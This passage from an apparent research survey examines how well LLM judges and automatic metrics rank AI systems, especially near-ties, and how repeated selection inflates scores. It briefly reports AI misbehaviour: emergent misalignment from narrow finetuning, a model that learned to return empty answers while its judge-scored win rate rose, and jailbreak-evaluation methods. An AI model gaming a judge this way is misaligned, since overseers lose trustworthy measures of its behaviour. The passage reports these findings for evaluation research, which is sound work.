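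A decisive judge gets the win rates wrong, but this can help it put systems in the right order. At a win rate of 60%, a team needs about 96 untied comparisons before the lead reaches two standard errors, but at 73% it needs only about 15. Across the 48 set-ups, α had a correlation of 0.55 with tau, while the squared error of a judge's win rates had a correlation of only −0.19. How closely a judge reproduced the human win rates was therefore only weakly related to how well it ranked the systems.

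It is unclear why the judges are more decisive than human voters. One possible explanation is that voters have different tastes, which pulls human win rates toward 50%, while a single judge has only one set of tastes. Another is that judges recognize strong systems by surface features of their writing. Gera and colleagues find some support for the second explanation in the differences between judges but cannot settle the question.

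Their measure of a judge's bias toward a system is the average difference between the judge's win rates for that system and the human ones, after allowing for the judge's decisiveness. This is close to the variant-specific bias defined earlier. The standard deviation of these biases across systems, δ, ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 and correlated with tau at −0.56. Decisiveness and bias were almost unrelated, so a judge can be good on one and bad on the other. Llama 3.1 8B in the yes-or-no format had the smallest bias of all 48, but it was also the least decisive, and its tau was 0.74.

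Many judges shared the same biases. Most overrated the model Athene-70B, often putting it first. Voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38. A panel of these judges would have repeated both mistakes. Judges were less consistent in favoring their own models. When judging, Llama 3 70B raised its own win rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in three formats but not in the fourth, and most other judges showed no clear effect.

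### A preregistered test

Han and Kim tested the optimistic reading of such results, that judges can disagree with people on many items and still rank systems similarly. They wrote down their hypotheses and froze their analysis code before requesting the judges' verdicts. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. They disclose that they dropped one of the six registered judges for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results.

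Han and Kim used 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025, each consisting of a user's request, two answers and the user's vote. This removes the mismatch in JuStRank, because the judges evaluated the same answers as the voters. The nine systems were all strong models of their time, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which voters ranked first, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they ranked last. The field was therefore narrower than JuStRank's, but in 23 of the 33 pairs with enough battles, the human win rate was at least ten percentage points from 50%. Each judge saw every battle twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and Han and Kim recorded a tie unless the judge picked the same system both times.

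| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs ranked in the wrong order (of 36) | Clear conclusions that match the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

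The last column covers the 23 pairs where the votes favor one system by a statistically significant margin. A judge's conclusion counts as clear if its own margin is also significant.

The median tau was 0.67, so the prediction failed. Without GPT-6 Luna it would have been 0.78, still below the threshold. The difference between 0.89 and 0.67 is only four pairs, but the gap between the best judges and Luna is much larger, and a team using Luna as its proxy would have ranked the systems little better than chance.

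Haiku and Flash-Lite, two of the cheapest judges, ranked the systems more like the voters than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did. The judges' preferences for particular companies may explain this. Voters put the three Claude systems in the last three places. Opus and Sonnet favored Claude systems more than the voters did, by 10 and 7 percentage points, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Haiku and Flash-Lite were harsher on Claude systems than the voters were, and more generous to the Google and OpenAI systems in the top four places. These biases exaggerated the voters' preferences, so they had little effect on the ranking. Luna favored Claude systems by 25 points, which probably accounts for much of its low tau.

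If this explanation is right, the high tau of Haiku and Flash-Lite may not hold for another set of systems. Flash-Lite favors Google's systems, which voters also happened to like in this set.

Luna ran with its reasoning mode turned off, so Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or this setting caused its poor result. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, so turning reasoning off doesn't always make a judge perform poorly.

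### Checking one judge with another

A team without human labels often repeats a comparison with a judge from a different company and trusts the result if the winner is the same. Han and Kim tested this with their three cheapest judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, a single judge's clear conclusions matched the voters' 80% of the time, and conclusions that two judges shared matched 90% of the time.

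All of this gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 pairs and wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other changed nothing. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree left conclusions for only eight of the 23 pairs (35%), seven of them correct. A team that had started with Haiku would have lost 15 correct conclusions and kept its only wrong one.

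A team without human labels doesn't know whether its second judge resembles Flash-Lite or Luna. Frequent disagreement between the two judges suggests that at least one is unreliable, but doesn't show which. Frequent agreement is weaker evidence that both are reliable, because judges can share a bias. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts a judge needs to pick the voters' winner reliably. For each of the 23 pairs with a human gap of at least ten points, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles and found the smallest size at which at least 95% of samples favored that winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 battles on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so a well-aligned judge can be less noisy than individual voters. Sonnet failed to reach 95% at any sample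 size on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

More verdicts would probably not help with many of those pairs, since the judge's win rate was close to 50% or on the wrong side of it. For a team with a fixed budget, the choice of judge therefore matters more than the number of prompts, at least when the systems are this far apart. Testing several judges is also affordable, since the judging for the whole study cost about $157.

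### What the human votes can and cannot show

A kappa of 0.2 or 0.3 is low, but much of the disagreement may come from the votes. Each battle has only one user's vote, and that user may have had unusual taste or read carelessly. The study also left out battles that users declared ties, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement, and the judges returned ties on 12% to 22% of battles.

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the battles where none of them gave a tie. If their disagreements were independent, that figure would be 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have preferred an answer that most readers would think worse, in which case every competent judge would disagree. These explanations can't be told apart with only one vote per battle. But when results were averaged over all the battles for each pair of systems, the three judges shared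 a wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs, which suggests that voter noise causes much of the shared disagreement.

Averaging many votes shows fairly well which system Arena's users liked better, but not which gave more accurate or safer answers. Han and Kim therefore describe Haiku as closer to the voters and do not claim that its verdicts are more correct. They suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test this. If a team's final evaluator is a panel of ordinary users, these results are a reason to try the small judge first. They are much less informative for a team whose final evaluator is an expert audit for sycophancy, where pleasing the user is part of the problem.

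### Agreement between judges

Many papers include a smaller check, in which the researchers score the same models with a second judge and report that the ranking holds.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. The researchers trained eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured how much more each misbehaved afterward. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers separately and ranked the eight models in the same order.

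*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer what an image or video implies but does not show. Three judges from different companies graded five models that spanned the paper's leaderboard, and ranked them in the same order. One judge was stricter than the other two by an average of 2.4 points, but by about the same amount for every model. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, the remaining difference was about one point or less in the cases examined, where a judge graded a model from its own company.

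| Study | Systems ranked | Spread | Reference | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gera and colleagues | 59 | Strong and weak models together | Human votes on other prompts | τ from 0.36 to 0.83 |
| Han and Kim | 9 | Strong models from 2025 | Human votes on the same answers | τ from 0.17 to 0.89 (ρ from 0.22 to 0.97) |
| Domingues and colleagues | 8 | 0.001 to 0.565, where 1 is the worst possible shift | A second judge | ρ = 1.00 |
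| Guo and colleagues | 5 | 27% to 54% of tasks solved | Two other judges | ρ = 1.0 |

The perfect correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, since two random orders of eight models would match once in 40,320 tries. But these checks were easier to pass than the comparisons with human votes. Most of the models were far apart, and the judges scored the same answers, so a model's lucky or unlucky answers shifted all the judges' scores in the same direction. In the visual benchmark, the judges also had a human-written reference answer and a list of required points for every question, so their scores depended less on taste than a choice between two answers would.

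Even in these comparisons, a few systems were so close that their order could easily have changed. The strict judge put Claude Fable 5 ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 0.2 points, or about one task out of 522. Domingues and colleagues treat two Gemma models as tied, although both of their judges ranked the same one first.

A second judge is also a weaker reference than a person. On single answers, Domingues and colleagues' two judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, averaged over eight kinds of misbehavior, but with a human annotator at only 0.59 and 0.60. For answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, kappa was 0.69 between the judges and 0.30 between each judge and the annotator, though from very few labeled answers. The human-labeled set deliberately included many hard cases, which could explain part of the difference. When they reweighted the labels used to select the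 judges so that they matched the full collection, agreement with the annotator did not rise, but that estimate rests on the equivalent of about 35 answers. Since the annotator labeled single answers, these figures don't show whether a person would have ranked the eight models differently.

Larger panels show the same pattern. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges voted on the same battles. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement is voter noise, but noise cannot explain the shared mistake on Fiedler's biology questions, because those had an answer key.

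Judges can also agree about a measure that leaves out something important. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize a person from a picture, voice or text and answer questions about them. The model should decline to answer when the person is missing from the material. On the answerable questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash at medium effort scored 60.1% and MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 41.7%. When the score also covered the unanswerable questions, MiniCPM led 39.3% to 35.7%, because Gemini rarely declined. A second judge that graded only the answerable questions could have confirmed Gemini's 18-point lead without revealing that Gemini rarely declined the unanswerable ones.

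## Do the rankings hold when the variants are nearly equal?

Most of the systems in the studies above differed widely in quality, whereas the variants in a development loop often differ by only a point or two. A proxy can rank widely separated systems almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on close ones, and this failure barely lowers the usual correlations.

Suppose a team tests a proxy on 16 systems: eight models, each in two slightly different versions. The models are ten points apart, and the two versions of each model are one point apart. Only eight of the 120 pairs are two versions of the same model. A proxy that ranks the models correctly but orders the versions at random gets about four pairs wrong. Its decision accuracy is about 97% and its Kendall's tau is about 0.93, even though it can't help the team choose between versions of a model.

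A correlation shrinks when the things being ranked cover a narrower range, even if the evaluator makes the same errors. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. A wider range raises the correlation, which is why Landesberg got a much higher one after adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the data.

### The chance of error at a given gap

Assume that the proxy's score for each variant carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *b*. This error includes both sampling noise and variant-specific bias. When the team subtracts one score from another, the two error variances add up, so the difference has an error with standard deviation √(*b*² + *b*²) = *b*√2. The proxy names the wrong winner if that error outweighs the true gap *g*:

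chance of the wrong winner = Φ(−*g* / (*b*√2))

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Here are the results for *b* = 2 points, slightly less than the sampling noise that the flattery team gets from 200 prompts:

| True gap | Wrong winner, independent errors | Wrong winner, errors correlated at 0.75 |
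|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| 5 points | 3.9% | 0.02% |
| 2 points | 24% | 8% |
| 1 point | 36% | 24% |
| 0.5 points | 43% | 36% |

The last column is included because a judge may make similar errors on variants of one model. The variants answer the same prompts and tend to write alike, so a judge that scores one too high or too low often does the same with the other, and the shared part of the error cancels in the comparison. If the two errors have correlation *r*, the standard deviation of their difference is *b*√(2(1 − *r*)), so a correlation of 0.75 gives half the value for independent errors. The formula for independent errors is therefore often too pessimistic for variants of one model. It may be about right for an ablation that changes the length or tone of the answers, if the judge's errors depend on length or tone.

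With independent errors, this proxy would have an expected tau of 0.98 on ten variants spaced five points apart and 0.45 on ten spaced half a point apart. To correctly rank two variants that are two points apart 95% of the time, it would need a *b* of about 0.86 points.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* measures a curve of this kind using stored results from hundreds of real models. The curve shows how often a small subset of a benchmark gives the same winner as the full benchmark, depending on the gap between the two models. The benchmarks use an answer key, so there is no judge bias. For models two points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing ten questions identified the better model more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods, including plain random sampling, did so more than 90% of the time.

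The paper treats a comparison as reliable if the subset and the full benchmark agree at least 80% of the time. With a subset of 25 questions, 51% of the comparisons among 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models fell short of that. These models are the same size and often score similarly, so they resemble a team's variants more than the models on a full leaderboard do.

### Gap-restricted tau

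Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested whether language-model judges have the same problem. They had judges rank 18 chat models by their answers to two sets of prompts, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, and compared the rankings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. They then recomputed tau using only pairs of models whose Arena ratings differed by at most a chosen threshold of *u* points and had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap.

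The confidence-interval rule excludes pairs that human voters could not separate. The voters' order for such a pair may depend on who happened to vote, so even a perfect judge would often contradict it. Including these pairs would lower tau at small gaps for every judge.

As Gao and colleagues lowered the threshold, tau fell sharply for almost all judges. With GPT-4o as the judge and the Alpaca Eval prompts, it fell by 0.25 for models whose ratings differed by about 40 points. GPT-4o's tau over all pairs was 0.70 to 0.75 in its better formats, so the drop leaves it at roughly 0.45 to 0.50, with about one pair in four in the wrong order. A 40-point lead on Arena's scale corresponds to winning about 56% of votes, and many ablations have smaller effects than that.

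Eighteen models make only 153 pairs, and a low threshold leaves few of them, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The models also came from different developers. Gao and colleagues are concerned about teams that use such judges to compare checkpoints trained from the same base model, but they did not test any. The judge might make more of the same errors on each of those checkpoints, which would make them easier to rank at the same gap.

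*The Progress Illusion* (2025) also reports that every language-model evaluator it tested correlated poorly with human judgments when the models being compared performed similarly. It adds that a judge that compares every system with a single reference model ranks systems well only within a certain range of capability. A team that scores variants by their win rate against a fixed baseline may therefore have to replace the baseline as the variants improve.

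Some doubt about the human ranking remains even after excluding pairs with overlapping intervals. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, removing a very small, deliberately chosen fraction of the votes can change the ranking of the top models on Chatbot Arena. If a judge disagrees with that ranking about two leading models, the votes may be less reliable than the judge.

### Translation, summaries and search

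Researchers found the same weakness in the automatic metrics that came before language-model judges. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined machine translation metrics using the systems and human ratings from a 2019 competition. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. The competition's organizers judged metrics by Pearson's *r*, a correlation computed from the scores themselves. One very bad system can push this correlation close to 1, so Mathur and colleagues recalculated it without such outliers.

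*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied metrics that compare a machine's summary of a news article with one written by a person. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares meanings using a small language model. The paper computed tau only on pairs of systems whose metric scores were close.

| Metric and data | Statistic | All systems | Narrower comparison |
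|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English–German | *r* | 0.97 | 0.81 without two outliers |
| YiSi-2, English–German | *r* | 0.92 | −0.01 without two outliers |
| BERTScore, SummEval | τ | 0.77 | 0.42 on the closest 20% of pairs |
| ROUGE, SummEval | τ | 0.45 | 0.08 on pairs up to 0.5 points apart |
| ROUGE, REALSumm | τ | 0.73 | 0.00 on pairs up to 0.5 points apart |

The last two rows are the most troubling, because recent papers had reported an average improvement of half a ROUGE point on this kind of data. YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a human translation, apparently owed its high correlation to detecting obviously bad systems.

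An outlier can also lower a metric's correlation with human scores. For translation from Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when Mathur and colleagues removed an outlier that most metrics had overrated. They also warn that correlations over a few similar systems are unstable. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 on the top four.

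Gao and colleagues selected close pairs by the gap in human scores, so their results show how often a judge finds the better system when the real difference is small. Deutsch and colleagues selected them by the gap in metric scores, the only gap a developer can see when making a decision, so their results indicate how far to trust a small reported gain. However, Deutsch and colleagues did not exclude pairs that people could not separate, and their human scores covered only 100 articles per system. Human rankings from two such samples of articles would agree at a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85, so noise in the human scores probably explains part of the fall.

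Mathur and colleagues also examined BLEU gains of one or two points, since most published work reported gains of about that size. Human raters confirmed the improvement only about half the time. In most of the other cases they found no significant difference, which is less serious than a reversed ranking. When BLEU showed no significant difference between two systems, people still preferred one of them in half the cases. A team that ignored all insignificant BLEU differences would therefore have discarded many real improvements.

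In document search, where Voorhees found very stable rankings, results are more mixed when a model replaces the human assessors. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) compared rankings based on human relevance labels with rankings based on GPT-4's labels, using five years of a search competition with 35 to 100 entries a year. They computed both the usual tau and a top-weighted version, which penalizes mistakes near the top more heavily.

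Their results depend on the measure used to turn labels into a score for each search system. With average precision, tau was between 0.62 and 0.85, and the top-weighted version was lower every year, between 0.49 and 0.72. With NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the results, tau was between 0.80 and 0.90 and the top-weighted version between 0.77 and 0.85. So GPT-4's labels ordered the best systems less reliably than the rest, but with NDCG the difference was modest in most years.

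Otero and colleagues also tested each pair of systems for a statistically significant difference under both sets of labels. Among pairs that did not differ significantly under the human labels, between 36% and 72% differed significantly under GPT-4's labels, even with equal numbers of queries. They call these false positives and conclude that GPT-4's labels are biased toward significant differences.

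That conclusion seems too strong. The human and GPT-4 labels covered different queries, so two sets of human labels would also have disagreed. A real difference between a pair can also fail to reach significance in a sample of 43 to 82 queries, and may then be significant in a second sample. Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from GPT-4 would require human labels for a second set of queries.

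### Comparisons that alignment teams make

Direct evidence on near-ties between alignment methods is scarcer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing data for preference training. In this training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and the training makes the preferred answer more likely. The team can pick the pairs at random or use *active selection*, which looks for the most informative pairs. In this study, active selection takes prompts on which the model is uncertain and then pairs of answers that the model rates very differently.

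They trained small models with different judges and measured each trained model's win rate against the model it started from. The table gives the win rate with active selection minus the win rate with random selection, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Judge | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 |
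| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | +22.8 | −1.2 | +18.5 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 |
| General instructions | DeBERTa | −36.8 | −11.2 | −15.2 |
| General instructions | Skywork | +7.5 | +18.9 | +3.0 |

On general instructions, random selection scores higher than the alternative for all three models with DeBERTa but lower for all three with Skywork. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. With Skywork, for example, Qwen's win rate after random selection had a standard deviation of 22 points across the three runs. The 18.7-point deficit with GPT-5 mini is much clearer because the standard deviations there were about one point.

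The table shows that whether active selection helped depended on the judge. In each setting, the same judge labeled the training pairs and scored the result, so changing the judge also changed the trained models. The table therefore doesn't show how two judges would rank the same variants, but the finding matters to any team that uses one cheap judge for both labeling and scoring.

A variant can also be broken despite a high win rate from a judge. In one run, Gemma learned from the Beaver judge to return empty answers to all 16 test prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%. After training with DeBERTa on random harmlessness pairs, Llama and Gemma each lost an average of 12 points on standard benchmarks, with huge variation between runs. The average loss was less than one point with active selection. Active selection therefore had an advantage in benchmark accuracy for fragile models, which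 Oh and colleagues would have missed if they had measured only win rates.

A result from Oh and colleagues is more encouraging for cheap judges. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B on general instructions, random selection won by 5.7 points with GPT-5 as the judge, 6.5 with GPT-5 mini and 4.3 with GPT-5 nano. A team using GPT-5 nano would therefore have made the same decision as one using GPT-5. However, these judges come from one family and may share biases.

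Evaluators can differ even when they use the same judge model. In tests of how well a model resists jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safety training), an evaluator decides from each answer whether the attack succeeded. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators with human labels. Five of them use a general-purpose judge model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that differences between them would reflect their instructions and procedures.

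The four evaluators define success differently. JailbreakBench uses one overall verdict. JailbreakRadar counts an answer as a success if it is relevant, adds some substance and either gives some of the requested information or expresses willingness to do so. StrongReject scores refusals as zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. A training method that makes a model sound willing while saying little of use would probably look less safe under JailbreakRadar than under StrongReject or JADES.

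JADES agreed most closely with the human labels. The first test set had 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people had marked 73 as successes. JADES was 95.2% accurate on this set and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failures. JailbreakBench's evaluator was 85.5% accurate, and only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successes according to the human labels. The set came from the makers of JailMeter, another evaluator in the comparison. JADES also did best on a second set, but its own makers built that set.

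Mu points out that false positives inflate the measured success rate, but false negatives offset some of that inflation. The published percentages imply that JADES made about 16 mistakes on the 330 answers and JailbreakBench about 48, of which about 30 were false positives and 18 were false negatives. Because JailbreakBench's errors largely canceled, it would give a success rate of 25.8%, compared with 23.3% for JADES and 22.1% for the human labels.

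How much those mistakes affect a comparison of two safety-trained variants depends on how they are distributed between the variants. In the worst case that Dorner and colleagues describe, every mistake favors the same variant, which would shift the comparison by 29 points with JailbreakBench's evaluator and by 10 with JADES. A tenth of the 29-point shift would be enough to reverse a two-point gap.

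### What a near-tie costs

A wrong choice between two variants costs the team the gap between them, so the most likely mistakes are also the cheapest. The average loss from one choice is the gap multiplied by the chance of error:

expected regret = *g* · Φ(−*g* / (*b*√2))

With *b* at two points, the average loss is 0.002 points for a gap of ten, 0.48 for a gap of two and 0.21 for a gap of half a point. The loss peaks at a gap of about 2.1 points and never exceeds 0.24*b*, which is less than half a point here. Tossing a coin between variants two points apart would lose one point on average, so a proxy that is wrong 24% of the time halves the loss.

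In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare school texts and student essays in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the pairs of school texts, and for 9% of the closest quarter. Even so, its ranking of the texts had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Across all judges and both collections, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

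Brocai and Becker conclude that developers reject capable judges because of errors that do little harm. This holds for someone who wants a rough order of 200 texts. But they measure success by correlation over the whole range, which hides poor performance on close pairs. They accept that close pairs matter more on a leaderboard of similar models. The same is true for a team choosing among ablations.

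Deutsch and colleagues suggest that noisy metrics can still guide progress when variants are nearly equal. They compare research guided by these metrics to stochastic gradient descent, which improves a model through many small, imprecise steps. Some steps go the wrong way, but quality still rises on average as long as the metric has some positive correlation with quality. This assumes that the errors are not consistently in the same direction, because small losses can otherwise add up over many rounds.

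When two variants are too close to separate, a team can reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as training time. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, each training cycle took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random selection, so random selection is preferable unless the model is prone to collapse.

A wrong verdict does more harm when the team wants to learn from an ablation as well as pick a winner. If the flattery team wrongly concludes that factual questions do not help, its small model loses perhaps one point. But the team may then leave those questions out when it trains a larger model, where they might have helped more.

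## How much does repeated selection on a noisy score overstate progress?

Choosing the worse of two nearly equal variants does little harm, but a team makes many such choices during development, and each one favors variants whose scores were lucky. Suppose the proxy has no systematic error, so its scores differ from the final evaluator's only because of sampling noise. If all the scores are equally noisy, picking the top scorer is still the team's best bet. But the winner's score will be too high on average, by an amount that depends on the number of items and candidates.

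Suppose the flattery team's 40 variants are equally good, each with a true sycophancy rate of 12%. On 200 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 40 rates will be about 2.16 standard errors below the true rate on average, so the winner will score about 7%. Each score is an unbiased estimate before selection, but picking the lowest introduces bias because that variant probably had a favorable error. On 200 new prompts, the team should expect the winner to score 12%. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

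### How much of a winner's lead is real

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a loop that produces *K* candidates in each round, or generation. The candidates' true quality varies around the generation's mean with standard deviation *s*, and the measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation *e*. If both are normally distributed, then

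σ² = *s*² + *e*²

*h*² = *s*² / σ²

measured lead of the best candidate = σκ

real lead of the best candidate = *h*²σκ

Both leads are averages, measured from the generation's mean. The factor κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.16 for 40. The factor *h*² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. A candidate that scores *x* points above the mean is on average only *h*²*x* points better than the mean, and the rest of its lead is luck. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

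For example, let *s* be two points and let each item contribute a variance of 0.1, which is what you get if any two candidates have different results on about a fifth of the items. The noise is then √(0.1/*n*) for *n* items, and the best of four candidates has these leads:

| Items | Noise *e* | Real share *h*² | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 points | 6% | 8.4 points | 0.5 points |
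| 64 | 4.0 points | 20% | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 256 | 2.0 points | 51% | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,024 | 1.0 points | 80% | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |

As the selection set grows, the apparent gain shrinks and the real gain rises. A perfect evaluator would pick a winner 2.1 points above the mean. A team that chooses on 64 items gets about 45% of that gain, and a team that chooses on 1,024 items gets about 90%.

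Adding candidates increases the real lead and the overstatement in the same proportion. With 40 candidates instead of four, scored on 64 items, the measured lead is 9.6 points and the real lead is 2.0. Searching many candidates on a noisy score is therefore worthwhile if they take few resources to produce and test, as long as nobody treats the winning score as accurate.

A team can estimate *h*² from its own results. If the flattery team's 40 measured rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has one of 2.3, the true standard deviation is about √(3² − 2.3²) = 1.9 points and *h*² is about 0.41. A variant that scores six points above average is then probably about 0.41 × 6 = 2.5 points better than average. When Hu and Tang applied this kind of shrinkage to single rounds with 16 items, it reduced the average error in the winners' leads from 5.0 points to 0.6.

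These formulas describe the best candidate of a round whether or not the team keeps it. Most loops keep it only if it outscores the current version, the *incumbent*, and this filter increases the bias when most changes are harmful. For example, a change that lowers accuracy by four points, measured with a standard error of four points, will outscore the incumbent 16% of the time. When it does, the team will record an average gain of about two points for a change that actually loses four.

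### Twenty rounds of keeping what scores higher

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. Each loop starts from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In every round, the language model sees four of its mistakes and writes four new instructions. The loop scores them on a fixed selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). All three have answer keys, so the scores are free of judge bias.

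Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses and design in writing before the main study, ran each condition with eight random seeds, and scored the results on 600 held-out items. The table shows held-out gain and *inflation*, both in percentage points, for loops that keep whichever instruction scores higher. Held-out gain is the final instruction's improvement over the starting one on the held-out items. Hu and Tang define inflation as the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

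| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

Final selection-set scores were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77 (*p* = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

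A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K, where the gain from using 256 items instead of 16 was within the noise. More accurate scoring probably didn't help much on GSM8K because few candidates were better than the current instruction. In exploratory runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, the first rewrite often helped on TREC, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

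Inflation rose quickly and then leveled off. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds, 11.8 over rounds four to ten and 13.6 after that, measured relative to the starting instruction's chance error on the same items.

The model predicted the average overstatement in the first round well. Among changes accepted in that round, it was 9.1 points with 16 items and 3.2 with 64, compared with predictions of 9.0 and 3.8. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0, though only four changes were accepted. The formula therefore gives the rough size of the overstatement, but it isn't precise enough to correct a particular score to the nearest point.

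### Prompt optimizers

Many developers use a ready-made optimizer for this kind of search. GEPA examines failures, rewrites the instruction, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with a newer model, Qwen3.5 4B, and compared the gain in validation score with the gain on held-out items. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 2,250 scored answers.

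| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Measured gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's validation score overstated its gain on TREC by 26.5 points, yet the instruction it returned was about as good as the one it found with 256 items. Scoring each candidate used less of the budget with the smaller set, so GEPA collected 91 candidates instead of nine before the budget ran out. The wider search seems to have made up for the noisier selection. MIPROv2 had nearly the same list of instructions in both conditions, so the smaller set did not widen its search, and its real gain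 on TREC was half as large with 16 items as with 256. These results concern the optimizers' internal validation scores, whereas GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets.

The overstatement is larger relative to the real gain when the search starts from a good instruction, because less room for improvement remains. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best program with 16 validation items, the validation gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, while the held-out gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

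### Stricter rules for accepting a change

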